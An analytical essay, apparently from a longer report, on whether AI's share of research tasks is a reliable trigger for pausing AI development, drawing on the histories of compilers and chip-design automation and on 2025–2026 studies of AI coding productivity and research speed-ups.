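Computing has automated its own development before. Compilers took over the writing of machine code from the late 1950s, and design software took over most of the detailed drawing of chips from the 1980s. Both made it easier to build better computers, which then ran better tools, but this feedback loop did not lead to runaway progress in either case. A trigger set at 50% automation of a fixed task list would still have required a pause in programming around 1958 and in chip design by 1995.

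### Programming before and after FORTRAN

A processor follows machine code, a long sequence of simple instructions written as numbers. Until 1954 people wrote almost all programs in machine code or in assembly language, which gives the instructions short names. John Backus led the IBM team that built FORTRAN, the first widely used compiler. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that programmers spent much of their effort working around the machines' defects. Many machines had no built-in way to handle decimal fractions, and some could compute AND but not OR. Programmers saw their work as a creative art and believed that nobody could automate it well, because the automatic systems they had tried made the computer run five to ten times slower.

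When programs were written by hand, the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the machine. A quarter to half of the machine's time went to debugging, so programming and debugging could take three-quarters of the centre's budget. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) reports that planning, writing and debugging usually took more than 90% of the time needed to solve a problem. Making the general plan was often a small job compared with turning it into machine instructions.

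A compiler does that second job. The programmer writes a formula in notation close to ordinary mathematics, and the compiler works out the order of the operations, where to keep each number, and how to step through a table of data efficiently. Backus and colleagues describe one early user who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. He thought coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging.

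They warn that one job chosen by a system's makers is a poor measure of its value. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) gives better figures. One FORTRAN statement produced seven machine instructions on average, not counting shared library routines. A company that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records found that FORTRAN cut the cost of each working instruction to about a quarter of what it had been.

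IBM released its Fortran compiler in April 1957. By 1958, it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 IBM 704 computers at about 60 sites. Today compilers produce almost all machine code, and people write it by hand only in special cases, such as small parts of an operating system.

### When a compiler trigger would have fired

Automation's share of programming, if measured by counting machine instructions much as Anthropic counts merged lines of code, would have passed 50% in 1958, about a year after FORTRAN's release.

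Weighting by the effort that programming took before FORTRAN gives a somewhat later date for the share passing 50%. If cost is a fair stand-in for hours, a fourfold cut in cost means that FORTRAN removed three-quarters of the old work. A site that used FORTRAN for everything would have had a share of 75%. When FORTRAN produced half of the instructions, the share across all sites would have been about 38%, and it would have passed 50% once FORTRAN produced two-thirds. But many sites already used FORTRAN for 80% or more of their work in April 1958, so their share would have been at least 60%.

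The gain in speed was much smaller than these shares suggest. Backus and colleagues estimated that preparing a program made up about two-thirds of the cost of solving a scientific problem. Cutting that part to a quarter of its original cost would have halved the total. That is a large gain, but it happens only once, because the compiler could not also plan the calculation or decide which problem was worth solving.

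A cautious observer in 1958 would still have had some reason to worry. Researchers were using FORTRAN for some of the earliest AI research, writing programs that played chess and proved theorems in geometry. Some of them told Backus that these programs would have been virtually impossible to write in machine code. He expected compilers to speed up research on machine thinking, and that research to improve compilers in turn. People now worry about the same kind of feedback loop, but this one took decades to produce an AI that could write useful programs from ordinary instructions.

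### Brooks's nine-tenths

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) gives the best-known explanation of why tools like this bring limited gains. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist, divided programming into essential work, which is deciding exactly what a program should do and how its parts fit together, and accidental work, which is expressing those decisions in a form the machine accepts. Compilers had removed much of the accidental work, and most observers credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Brooks predicted that no single later development would bring even a tenfold gain within ten years.

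Brooks's argument uses the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *a* of present effort is accidental, removing all of it leaves 1 − *a*, and productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain therefore requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths, and Brooks thought it was far lower by 1986. Luu points out in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, a critique of Brooks's essay, that Brooks put the essential part at half or more, which would limit all future gains from better tools to a factor of two.

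Brooks's fraction is a share of the work people do now, whereas a fixed task list covers the work they used to do. The automated share of that list can therefore be close to 100% even when Brooks's fraction is small. At the example lab, AI has taken over 70% of the old work, but those tasks take only seven of the present 37 hours, so eliminating them would speed the lab up by just 23%.

Updating the task list causes the opposite problem. Brooks quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who complained that "automatic programming" had only ever meant programming in a higher-level language than the current one. Each time a tool took over part of the work, people stopped calling that part programming. By the 1980s, few programmers would have listed "translate the program into machine code" among their tasks. By 1986, machines had therefore taken over most of the work on the 1954 list, but very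 little of the work on a list written that year.

### Automating chip design

Chips consist of gates, tiny circuits that each perform one logical operation. Engineers once chose and connected the gates themselves, then drew the shapes and wires that the factory would print. Logic synthesis automated the first job. An engineer describes how data should move between a chip's storage elements at each tick of its clock, and the software generates a network of gates that does this. Automatic layout, or "place and route", then positions the gates and routes the wires between them.

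The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a forecast that the chip industry drew up jointly, tracked what these tools did for productivity. The figures in ITRS's *Design* (2003) start in 1990, when engineers began to describe chips in this more abstract way. A designer then completed about 4,000 gates a year. By 2003 the figure was 125,000, so a million gates needed eight designers for a year instead of 250. This is a 31-fold gain, or about 30% a year. (The roadmap prints 39.6% a year, which doesn't match its own table.)

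These figures imply how much of the 1990 work is no longer needed. If designers get 31 times as much done, each gate takes 1/31 of the effort it took in 1990, so 97% of the work is no longer needed. The last column below counts only the gains from software that automated a design step.

| Year | Improvement | Gates per designer per year | Share of 1990 work gone | Share gone through automation alone |
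| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1993 | Software places and wires blocks of gates | 5,550 | 28% | 28% |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block through every stage | 9,090 | 56% | 28% |
| 1997 | Designers reuse small finished blocks | 40,000 | 90% | 28% |
| 1999 | Designers reuse large finished blocks | 56,000 | 93% | 28% |
| 2001 | One set of tools covers synthesis and layout | 91,000 | 96% | 56% |
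| 2003 | Software divides up and runs the testing | 125,000 | 97% | 68% |

A trigger at 50% would have fired in 1995 if it counted all the improvements, or in 2001 if it counted only automation. The 1995 improvement was a change in how teams divided their work. Reuse brought the largest gains and is also hard to classify, because when a designer puts a finished block into a new chip, neither a person nor a machine repeats the design work. A lab that reuses old experiment code would have the same difficulty classifying the tasks on its list.

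The high shares are also a poor guide to speed. A Japanese industry group estimated that designers were completing 360,000 new gates a year by 1999, about six times the figure in the table. ITRS attributes the difference partly to the kinds of chip each estimate covered. Compared with 4,000 gates in 1990, the table's figure gives a share of 93% and a 14-fold speed-up, while the Japanese estimate gives a share of 99% and a 90-fold speed-up.

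### Where the gains went

Chips grew faster than designers' productivity. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so it would have grown 90-fold between 1990 and 2003. With a 31-fold gain in productivity, a chip that used all its transistors would have needed nearly three times as many designers as in 1990, even though the tools and reuse had removed 97% of the work per gate.

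ITRS's *Design* (2001) reported that the number of available transistors was growing faster than the ability to design them meaningfully, which the industry called the design productivity gap. In a projection for later chips, ITRS treated a 42% productivity gain per chip generation as insufficient and estimated that designers would need 100% to stay free to choose what went on the chip. Design tools still saved a lot of money. For one chip meant for handheld computers, the 2003 edition estimated a design cost of about $20 million, compared with $630 million with 1990 design methods. But ITRS (2007) called the cost of design the greatest threat to the industry's progress.

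Much of the human work moved to tasks that had once been small. By 2001, microprocessor teams had two engineers verifying designs for every one making them, and in 2003 the roadmap said the verification bottleneck had reached "crisis proportions". By then, software also made up 80% of the development cost of some products with built-in computers. A list of design tasks from 1990 could easily have given these jobs little weight or left them out.

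Chip research as a whole also needed more people. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research effort had to grow by about 7% a year to keep the pace steady. Over the same period, density doubled about 21 times while effort doubled about four times, so r, including any help that better chips gave to chip research, was about 5, higher than any of the estimates for software. Yet a self-sustaining loop would not have needed a constantly growing workforce.

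One likely reason is that design tools automated the smaller part of the research. According to ITRS, investment in manufacturing technology far exceeded investment in design technology. Better design software can't print finer patterns on silicon. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* reports that density had failed to double with each generation since 2008, partly because of limits on patterning and manufacturing. AI research may have a similar bottleneck in research compute, although it's much less clear that compute is irreplaceable.

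### Whether AI would take the new work too

People who expect AI to follow the same course think a rising share on an old list of tasks means that researchers have moved up a level, where they will keep finding work. Chan and colleagues expect that people may shift towards checking that experiments are well designed and correctly run, as chip engineers shifted towards verification. They also note that high-level languages let programmers build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended, although they no longer control each instruction.

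Brooks applied a version of this argument to AI. He thought AI would bring no breakthrough in programming because the hard part is "deciding what to say, not saying it". Clients usually don't know exactly what they want until they have tried an early version, so someone has to work it out with them. Choosing a research direction is similar, and it is the work AI has been slowest to take over.

The strongest objection is that compilers and layout tools could do only the jobs that people had built them for. FORTRAN took 18 person-years to build and could translate formulas, but no further improvement would have let it choose a research problem. The industry's table lists an improvement about every two years, and several of these needed their own software. When verification became the bottleneck, engineers had to invent tools for that too, and people did the work until those tools existed.

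Forethought describes a very different kind of system, one that can substitute for anyone who does AI research remotely. Such a system could also do any new job that appeared, provided the job didn't need a physical presence. Forethought also argues that new abilities have recently done far more to make AI useful than greater efficiency at old ones. GPT-3 was essentially a larger version of GPT-2, but it could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced babble. Making a compiler ten times faster would not give it new abilities.

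Brooks's distinction is also less reassuring than it was in 1986, because AI now does some of the deciding, which compilers never did. When Anthropic tested models on choosing the next research step, its best model usually chose better than researchers who had taken a detour, but not better than those whose choice was already good.

Supervising AI agents is a useful test of the two views because automation created this work. At Anthropic, automated systems do most of the monitoring and pass only the most serious cases to people, whereas in chip design people did most of the new verification work for years. But human review of code has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so AI has taken over only part of the new checking. The evidence so far seems to favour the objection, since a general-purpose system took on much of a new job almost as soon as the job appeared.

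Suppose the example lab's AI does everything on the original list except choosing directions and reviewing, so that its share is 85%. Suppose also that each project now needs checks on the agents' work that would take people 40 hours. If people do all the checking, a project takes 63.5 hours instead of the original 100, a speed-up of 1.6. If AI does 85% of the checking, again ten times faster than people, the project takes 33 hours and the speed-up is 3.0. AI's share of the original list is 85% in both cases.

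The lab could tell these cases apart by also reporting AI's share of the work that has appeared since it wrote the list. This figure would be zero in the first case and 85% in the second. It would be less precise than AI's share of the old list because it would depend on estimates of how long people would take to do jobs they had never done without AI. But a high share of the old list was a false alarm in 1958 and 1995 because people still had to do most of the new work, and the new figure would show whether that was still true.

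## Checking the share against what is actually delivered

Since 2025, researchers have been able to apply the compiler check to AI by comparing the share of work AI does with the increase in finished output. Most of the evidence comes from general software development, where companies and public websites keep detailed records, and only a few studies cover AI research. In both fields, output has so far risen much less than AI's share of the work would suggest.

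### What a share of code counts

Companies report AI's share of code more often than any other figure. Google said in late 2024 that AI wrote about a quarter of its new code, and later raised this to half and then to three-quarters. At Anthropic the share went from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The 80% figure counts only lines merged into the production codebase. The company's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. The 80% may be too low, because Anthropic's records don't credit Claude with every line it wrote, and some of the lines not credited to Claude came from other software.

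A count of merged lines misses much of what matters in research. A failed experiment may leave nothing in the codebase, even if it took days to write and ruled out a bad idea. The count also leaves out the time people spend deciding what to build, and it gives a thousand routine lines a thousand times the weight of one line that fixes a training run.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers had kept writing as much by hand as before, AI would have written 87.5% of the code. In general, if total output rises *m*-fold and people write as much as ever, AI's share is 1 − 1/*m*. A share above 80% is therefore possible even if AI has not replaced any of the code that people used to write. Anthropic's engineers have handed over most of the typing, but you can't tell that from the percentage alone.

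Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error in Anthropic's customer-facing service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. If AI's share were weighted by how long tasks took before AI, it might include all four years, although these fixes probably did little to improve the next model. Human code review is one bottleneck, and another is that staff now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

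Outsiders get much lower figures. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in over 30 million changes by 170,000 developers, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) is closer to AI research, covering the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period studied, 17% of their code submissions contained traces of AI use. Developers often submit AI's code under their own names, so a search for traces will miss much of it. A regulator relying only on public code could easily conclude that a lab was far below a limit it had already passed.

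### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

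By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's part, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two alternative methods gave average gains since adoption of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

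If AI works ten times faster than people, Amdahl's law predicts a 5.3-fold speed-up at a task share of 90%. By the same formula, a speed-up of 1.46 to 2.09 times would need a task share of only 35% to 58%. The gap is unsurprising because the 90% is the share of pull requests written by AI, which leaves out the work of planning and reviewing them.

The timing also differed. Output barely changed when the company announced its target. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and nearly doubled only after nine months of use. The gain was 44% in newer code and 12% in code repositories created before 2022, where it could have been due to chance. A trigger based on the speed-up in one part of a company could therefore misrepresent the speed-up in another.

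The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company did not reverse merged changes more often, but that doesn't rule out defects that take months to appear.

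A list of highly automated tasks drawn up at this company in 2026 would probably include review. AI took over review largely because people could not keep up, which is weak evidence that AI reviews as well as they do. Public code from AI developers suggests a similar change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the human review rates for AI-assisted and other submissions. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of submission, including those without signs of AI.

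He and colleagues describe their company as a near-ideal case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, and treat the gain as an upper bound for the industry. But the company makes customer-support software, so the bound may not apply to an AI lab whose staff use newer, unreleased models. Measuring spending would have suggested a much larger change. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on the main AI tool rose about 20-fold per developer, from $42 to $856 a month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

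### From lines of code to finished software

A merged pull request is still only a step towards a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, from lines of code to published releases. They used Microsoft's internal records to help identify when developers adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in 2025 might have been using AI privately.

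The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that edit code while the developer supervises; and agents that work alone and submit finished changes. The table adds up their effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column applies the results formula, 1 − 1/*m*, which gave 63% for the example lab.

| What is counted | Output after adopting the tools | Share of output that would be lost without AI |
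| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 74% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

A rule to pause when half of output depended on AI would have triggered a pause if output were measured in any unit from lines of code to pull requests, but not if it were measured in projects or releases. If the example lab had calculated its 2.7-fold speed-up by counting commits, its finished work might have grown only 1.3-fold.

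These totals are approximate. The 180% rise in commits is the sum of estimates from different groups of developers, which were 36% for autocomplete, 109% for supervised agents and 34% for agents working alone. Releases are rare, so the estimate for them depends on the minority of developers who had published one shortly before adopting AI. If the estimates for the different groups are independent, their standard errors imply a true gain in releases of about 21% to 40%.

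A drafter can use these figures to estimate how much higher a limit on activity would have to be than a limit on output. The percentage gain in commits was about six times the gain in releases (range 4.5 to 8.5). Suppose the aim is to pause when finished output has doubled. If the ratio stayed at six, commits would by then have risen by 600%, to seven times their old level (range 5.5 to 9.5). If people still made as many commits as before, AI's share of commits would be about 86% (range 82% to 89%). Under the same assumptions, a 50% limit on AI's share of commits would stop work when releases had risen by only about 17%.

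Lines of code need a far larger allowance, because their percentage increase was more than 50 times that of releases. No fixed allowance would be reliable, though, because the gap changes with the AI tools used. With autocomplete alone, commits rose only about 3.5 times as much as releases. Agents widened the gap by producing more code, but Demirer and colleagues expect it to narrow as AI learns to do the later stages of the work.

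From the autocomplete results, they also estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human work at the next stage. Tadepalli had found no estimate for research tasks, and one from general software is a poor replacement, but it gives a sense of scale. At a 70% task share, his formula gives a maximum speed-up of about 5 when σ is 0.25, compared with 3.3 when σ is 0 and 11.1 when σ is 0.5.

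The model also implies a limit on how much AI can raise releases by writing code alone. Demirer and colleagues estimate that 1% more output from one stage raises output at the next by 0.75%, if people's effort there stays the same. At these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because people would still have to turn it into working software at each of the five later stages. Autocomplete, which does little besides write code, raised releases by 10%. Supervised agents raised them by 20%, probably because they also help with the later stages. This suggests that a trigger should give more weight to AI taking over a late stage of research than to further growth in the amount of code it writes.

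A rise in releases doesn't always bring a rise in use. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before AI agents to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads were also flat for new Android apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or whether people have limited attention for them. Limited attention matters less inside an AI lab, which can use a better training method as soon as it has one. But a lab may have to wait for research compute to test an idea, which an app developer seldom has to do.

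### Trials that withhold AI

Both studies of developers rely on matching or statistical adjustment, because the developers decided for themselves whether to use AI. METR avoided this problem by running a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much.

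METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, which would make them 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero change in time.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task took.

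A trigger that measures how much output would be lost without AI could have the same problem. As AI's share rises, fewer people will agree to work without it, so the comparison gets harder to make just as the number approaches the limit. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, tasks it sets itself, and assigning each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. An employer could run this kind of trial more easily. If the example lab took AI away from ten randomly chosen researchers for a week, it would lose about 6% of that week's research. But the researchers would be out of practice at coding, which would inflate this figure.

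### Open-ended research

These trials and company studies concern general software, where a developer usually knows what a finished task looks like. Research is harder to check because people often disagree about whether a result is worth having. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) addressed this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. AI agents were given each paper's central question without the paper itself, and the paper's authors graded the agents' answer as if reviewing it for the conference.

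One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model faces data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate credit for experiments. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering, including repairing faulty cloud machines. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing.

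The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Before seeing any results, 12 of the study's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, but most correctly expected the papers to fall short for lack of creativity and judgement.

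The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. Both had dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, repeatedly rated their work poorly, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than rethinking the experiments. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent.

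AI did all the research for these two papers, so an assessor who only asked who did each task would have put AI's share at 100%. Epoch AI's scale ignores quality, so it would allow a rating of AL5 for much of the work. Under a rule based only on that share, a lab full of agents writing papers like these would have to pause. The opposite error is also possible. If human researchers rejected such papers and redid the work themselves, the lab's records might show a low share even though the agents were close to being useful.

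The study is small, and its reviewers were not neutral, since they knew that AI had written the papers and had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. They plan to test newer models. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at leading labs depends on open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a known score. Agents have beaten experts at several tasks with a known score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model.

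This uncertainty matters for a trigger. Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, an AI that cannot write a good conference paper could still greatly speed up work on the next model, and the rejections would be falsely reassuring. If progress is instead limited by judgement about what to try, the high share of Anthropic's code written by AI is weak evidence of how fast its models are improving. Anthropic's own tests of how well its models choose the next research step give some support to both views.

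OpenAI's claim falls between the two. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, the company said that by its own measurements it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed someone to intervene. All of these successes would count as tasks that AI helped to complete, but fewer than half would count as tasks it completed alone. AI's share would be lower if the total also included the tasks it failed.

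## Measuring the progress multiplier instead

If a developer finds that AI's share of the work is a poor guide to the speed of progress, it could measure the speed directly. The trigger would then be a multiple, such as AI progress going twice as fast as it would without AI's help. Anthropic's safety policy already has a test of roughly this kind. But people use "speed-up" for at least two quantities, and at the example lab one is 2.7 and the other is about 1.6.

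### Labour acceleration and the progress multiplier

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defines labour acceleration in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. AI accelerates research labour threefold if it is as useful to a company as having its employees run three times faster. The definition assumes that the company can spend as much on running the AI as it pays in salaries, and that it has perhaps six months to learn to use it. The baseline is the same staff with only the AI systems that were public in January 2023.

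The example lab's labour speed-up of 2.7 is nearly the same thing. The lab spends $20 million on AI workers and $50 million on salaries, so its speed-up might be somewhat higher with the full budget that Greenblatt allows.

The progress multiplier became widely known through *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The multiplier compares how much algorithmic progress a company makes in a week with AI and without it. If a week's progress with AI would otherwise have taken a week and a half, the multiplier is 1.5. The comparison includes time spent waiting for experiments. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 by January 2027. These figures were guesses, made before any lab had published much about its own speed.

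Greenblatt deliberately leaves out the waiting, because he wants to describe what an AI can do regardless of how many chips its owner has. But a trigger has to respond to how fast AI improves, which depends heavily on chips.

Companies also improve models by training them with more compute, which neither quantity includes. Greenblatt guesses that software accounts for two-fifths of AI progress. He estimates that an AI that accelerates labour threefold makes software progress 2.5 times as fast, after he takes a quarter off the gain for compute bottlenecks. Overall progress is then 2/5 × 2.5 + 3/5 = 1.6 times as fast. For tenfold labour acceleration, he estimates that overall progress is about 3.2 times as fast, after a larger reduction because compute limits the work more as labour grows.

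One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that companies now use AI to generate training data and grade the answers of models in training, which employees working twice as fast could hardly replace. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees do or typically would do. The reader then pointed out that this definition could understate AI's effect. An AI that was mediocre at researchers' usual tasks but superb at mass-producing training exercises might cause very fast progress while its labour acceleration stayed below 2. The progress multiplier would reflect that faster progress.

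### Converting the example lab's 2.7

If research labour and research compute count equally, the progress multiplier is the square root of the labour speed-up, which is how the example lab's 2.7 becomes about 1.6. If labour has some other weight *w* between 0 and 1, the formula becomes:

progress multiplier = (labour speed-up)^*w*

Greenblatt has elsewhere suggested a weight of 0.55, but Anthropic's statements imply a much lower one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing report released with the model in April, put the productivity gain of the company's staff at about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through such gains would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If 40 times the labour only doubles progress, *w* is about 0.19.

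| Labour's weight (*w*) | Example lab's progress multiplier | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Task share needed to double progress, with AI ten times faster than people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4 | 83% |
| 0.19 | 1.2 | about 40 | impossible |

In the first two rows, a limit of about 80% on the task share would take effect at nearly the same point as a limit of 2 on the multiplier. In the last row, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast even if the lab automated all its research.

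Anthropic may have set such a high requirement partly because it was considering overall progress, including progress from larger training runs. If software is two-fifths of the total, overall progress doubles only when software progress is 3.5 times as fast. With equal weights, that takes a labour speed-up of about 12, still well short of 40. The rest of the gap must come from a different view of how much research compute limits progress, and the published estimates of that limit are too weak to show which view is right.

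### Asking the staff

The easiest way to get a labour figure is to ask researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question. The poll was an informal, optional one on Slack with preset answers. The question also gave a 1.25-fold gain as an example, which could have pulled the answers down.

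METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also knew from its own 2025 trial how badly people judge these gains. The developers took longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

By October, staff's estimates of their own productivity had become hard to believe. According to The Indian Express, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. If the 12-fold figure were right and labour counted for half, Anthropic would have progressed about 3.5 times as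 fast as without AI, which is above the top of METR's range for the actual change in pace, 3 times.

### Working backwards from code

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, infers the labour speed-up from the eightfold rise in code merged by Anthropic's staff. He assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI. In the simplest version, where the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, the speed-up is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. It is well below eight because the other half of the work goes no faster.

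The estimate hardly changes with the elasticity, going from 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5 to 3.07 at 3. If extra code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If extra code is a good replacement, they would have moved most of their time into coding, and a modest gain in coding speed would explain the eightfold increase in code.

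The eightfold rise also gives some evidence about the elasticity. If code and other work had to be done in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes, even instant coding could only have doubled code output, because staff could at most have doubled their time on other work. An elasticity of 0.3 could explain the rise only if AI made coding 114 times faster and staff spent 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5, double the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for general software. If so, the example lab's 2.7, which assumes fixed proportions, is too low.

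These estimates treat a line of code today as equal to a line written before AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as much code per finished task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has lengthened by a factor in the middle of that range, the estimated speed-up falls to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent rise. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025.

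He also accounts for code that people wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool at METR that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. His central estimate of the speed-up from coding agents alone is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. At a weight of 0.55, that would give a progress multiplier of about 1.7.

### Trials, tests and forecasts

A randomised trial would give a firmer labour figure if enough researchers agreed to work without AI, but METR's trouble finding such researchers makes that unlikely. Even then, a trial that timed single tasks would leave the labour figure to be converted into a progress multiplier. To measure the multiplier directly, the example lab would have to split its staff and chips in half and have one half work without AI for long enough to produce comparable models. That half would lose 63% of its research work, so the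 lab would lose nearly a third of its total for months, and no company in a race is likely to volunteer for that.

Testing the AI takes far fewer resources. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access and gave the model five tasks, one of them a low-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR wanted to assess whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was building it. The test results are mainly evidence about the first question. The second depends on how staff used older models, which can't be learned by testing the new one. METR also didn't set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

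In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked AI experts and practised forecasters how likely a sharp acceleration was. Such forecasts could help a drafter choose a limit, but they are a poor way to tell whether a lab has reached it. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect the substantial acceleration that it found at Anthropic, and Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kwa was closer, guessing in July that overall research would probably go twice as fast once the labour speed-up reached 3.5, perhaps within a year or so.

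### Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend

The remaining method needs no labour figure. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores don't match the public ones. It fits a straight line through the scores of successive models, chooses a date after which the line may have become steeper, and divides the slope after that date by the slope before it.

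Mythos Preview was the first model well above the old trend line, and the measured speedup depended on where Anthropic put the bend. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose 15.5 points per year before the bend and 28.8 after it, or 1.9 times as fast. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it rose 15.7 points per year before and 67.4 after, or 4.3 times as fast, but this higher figure depends almost entirely on one new score.

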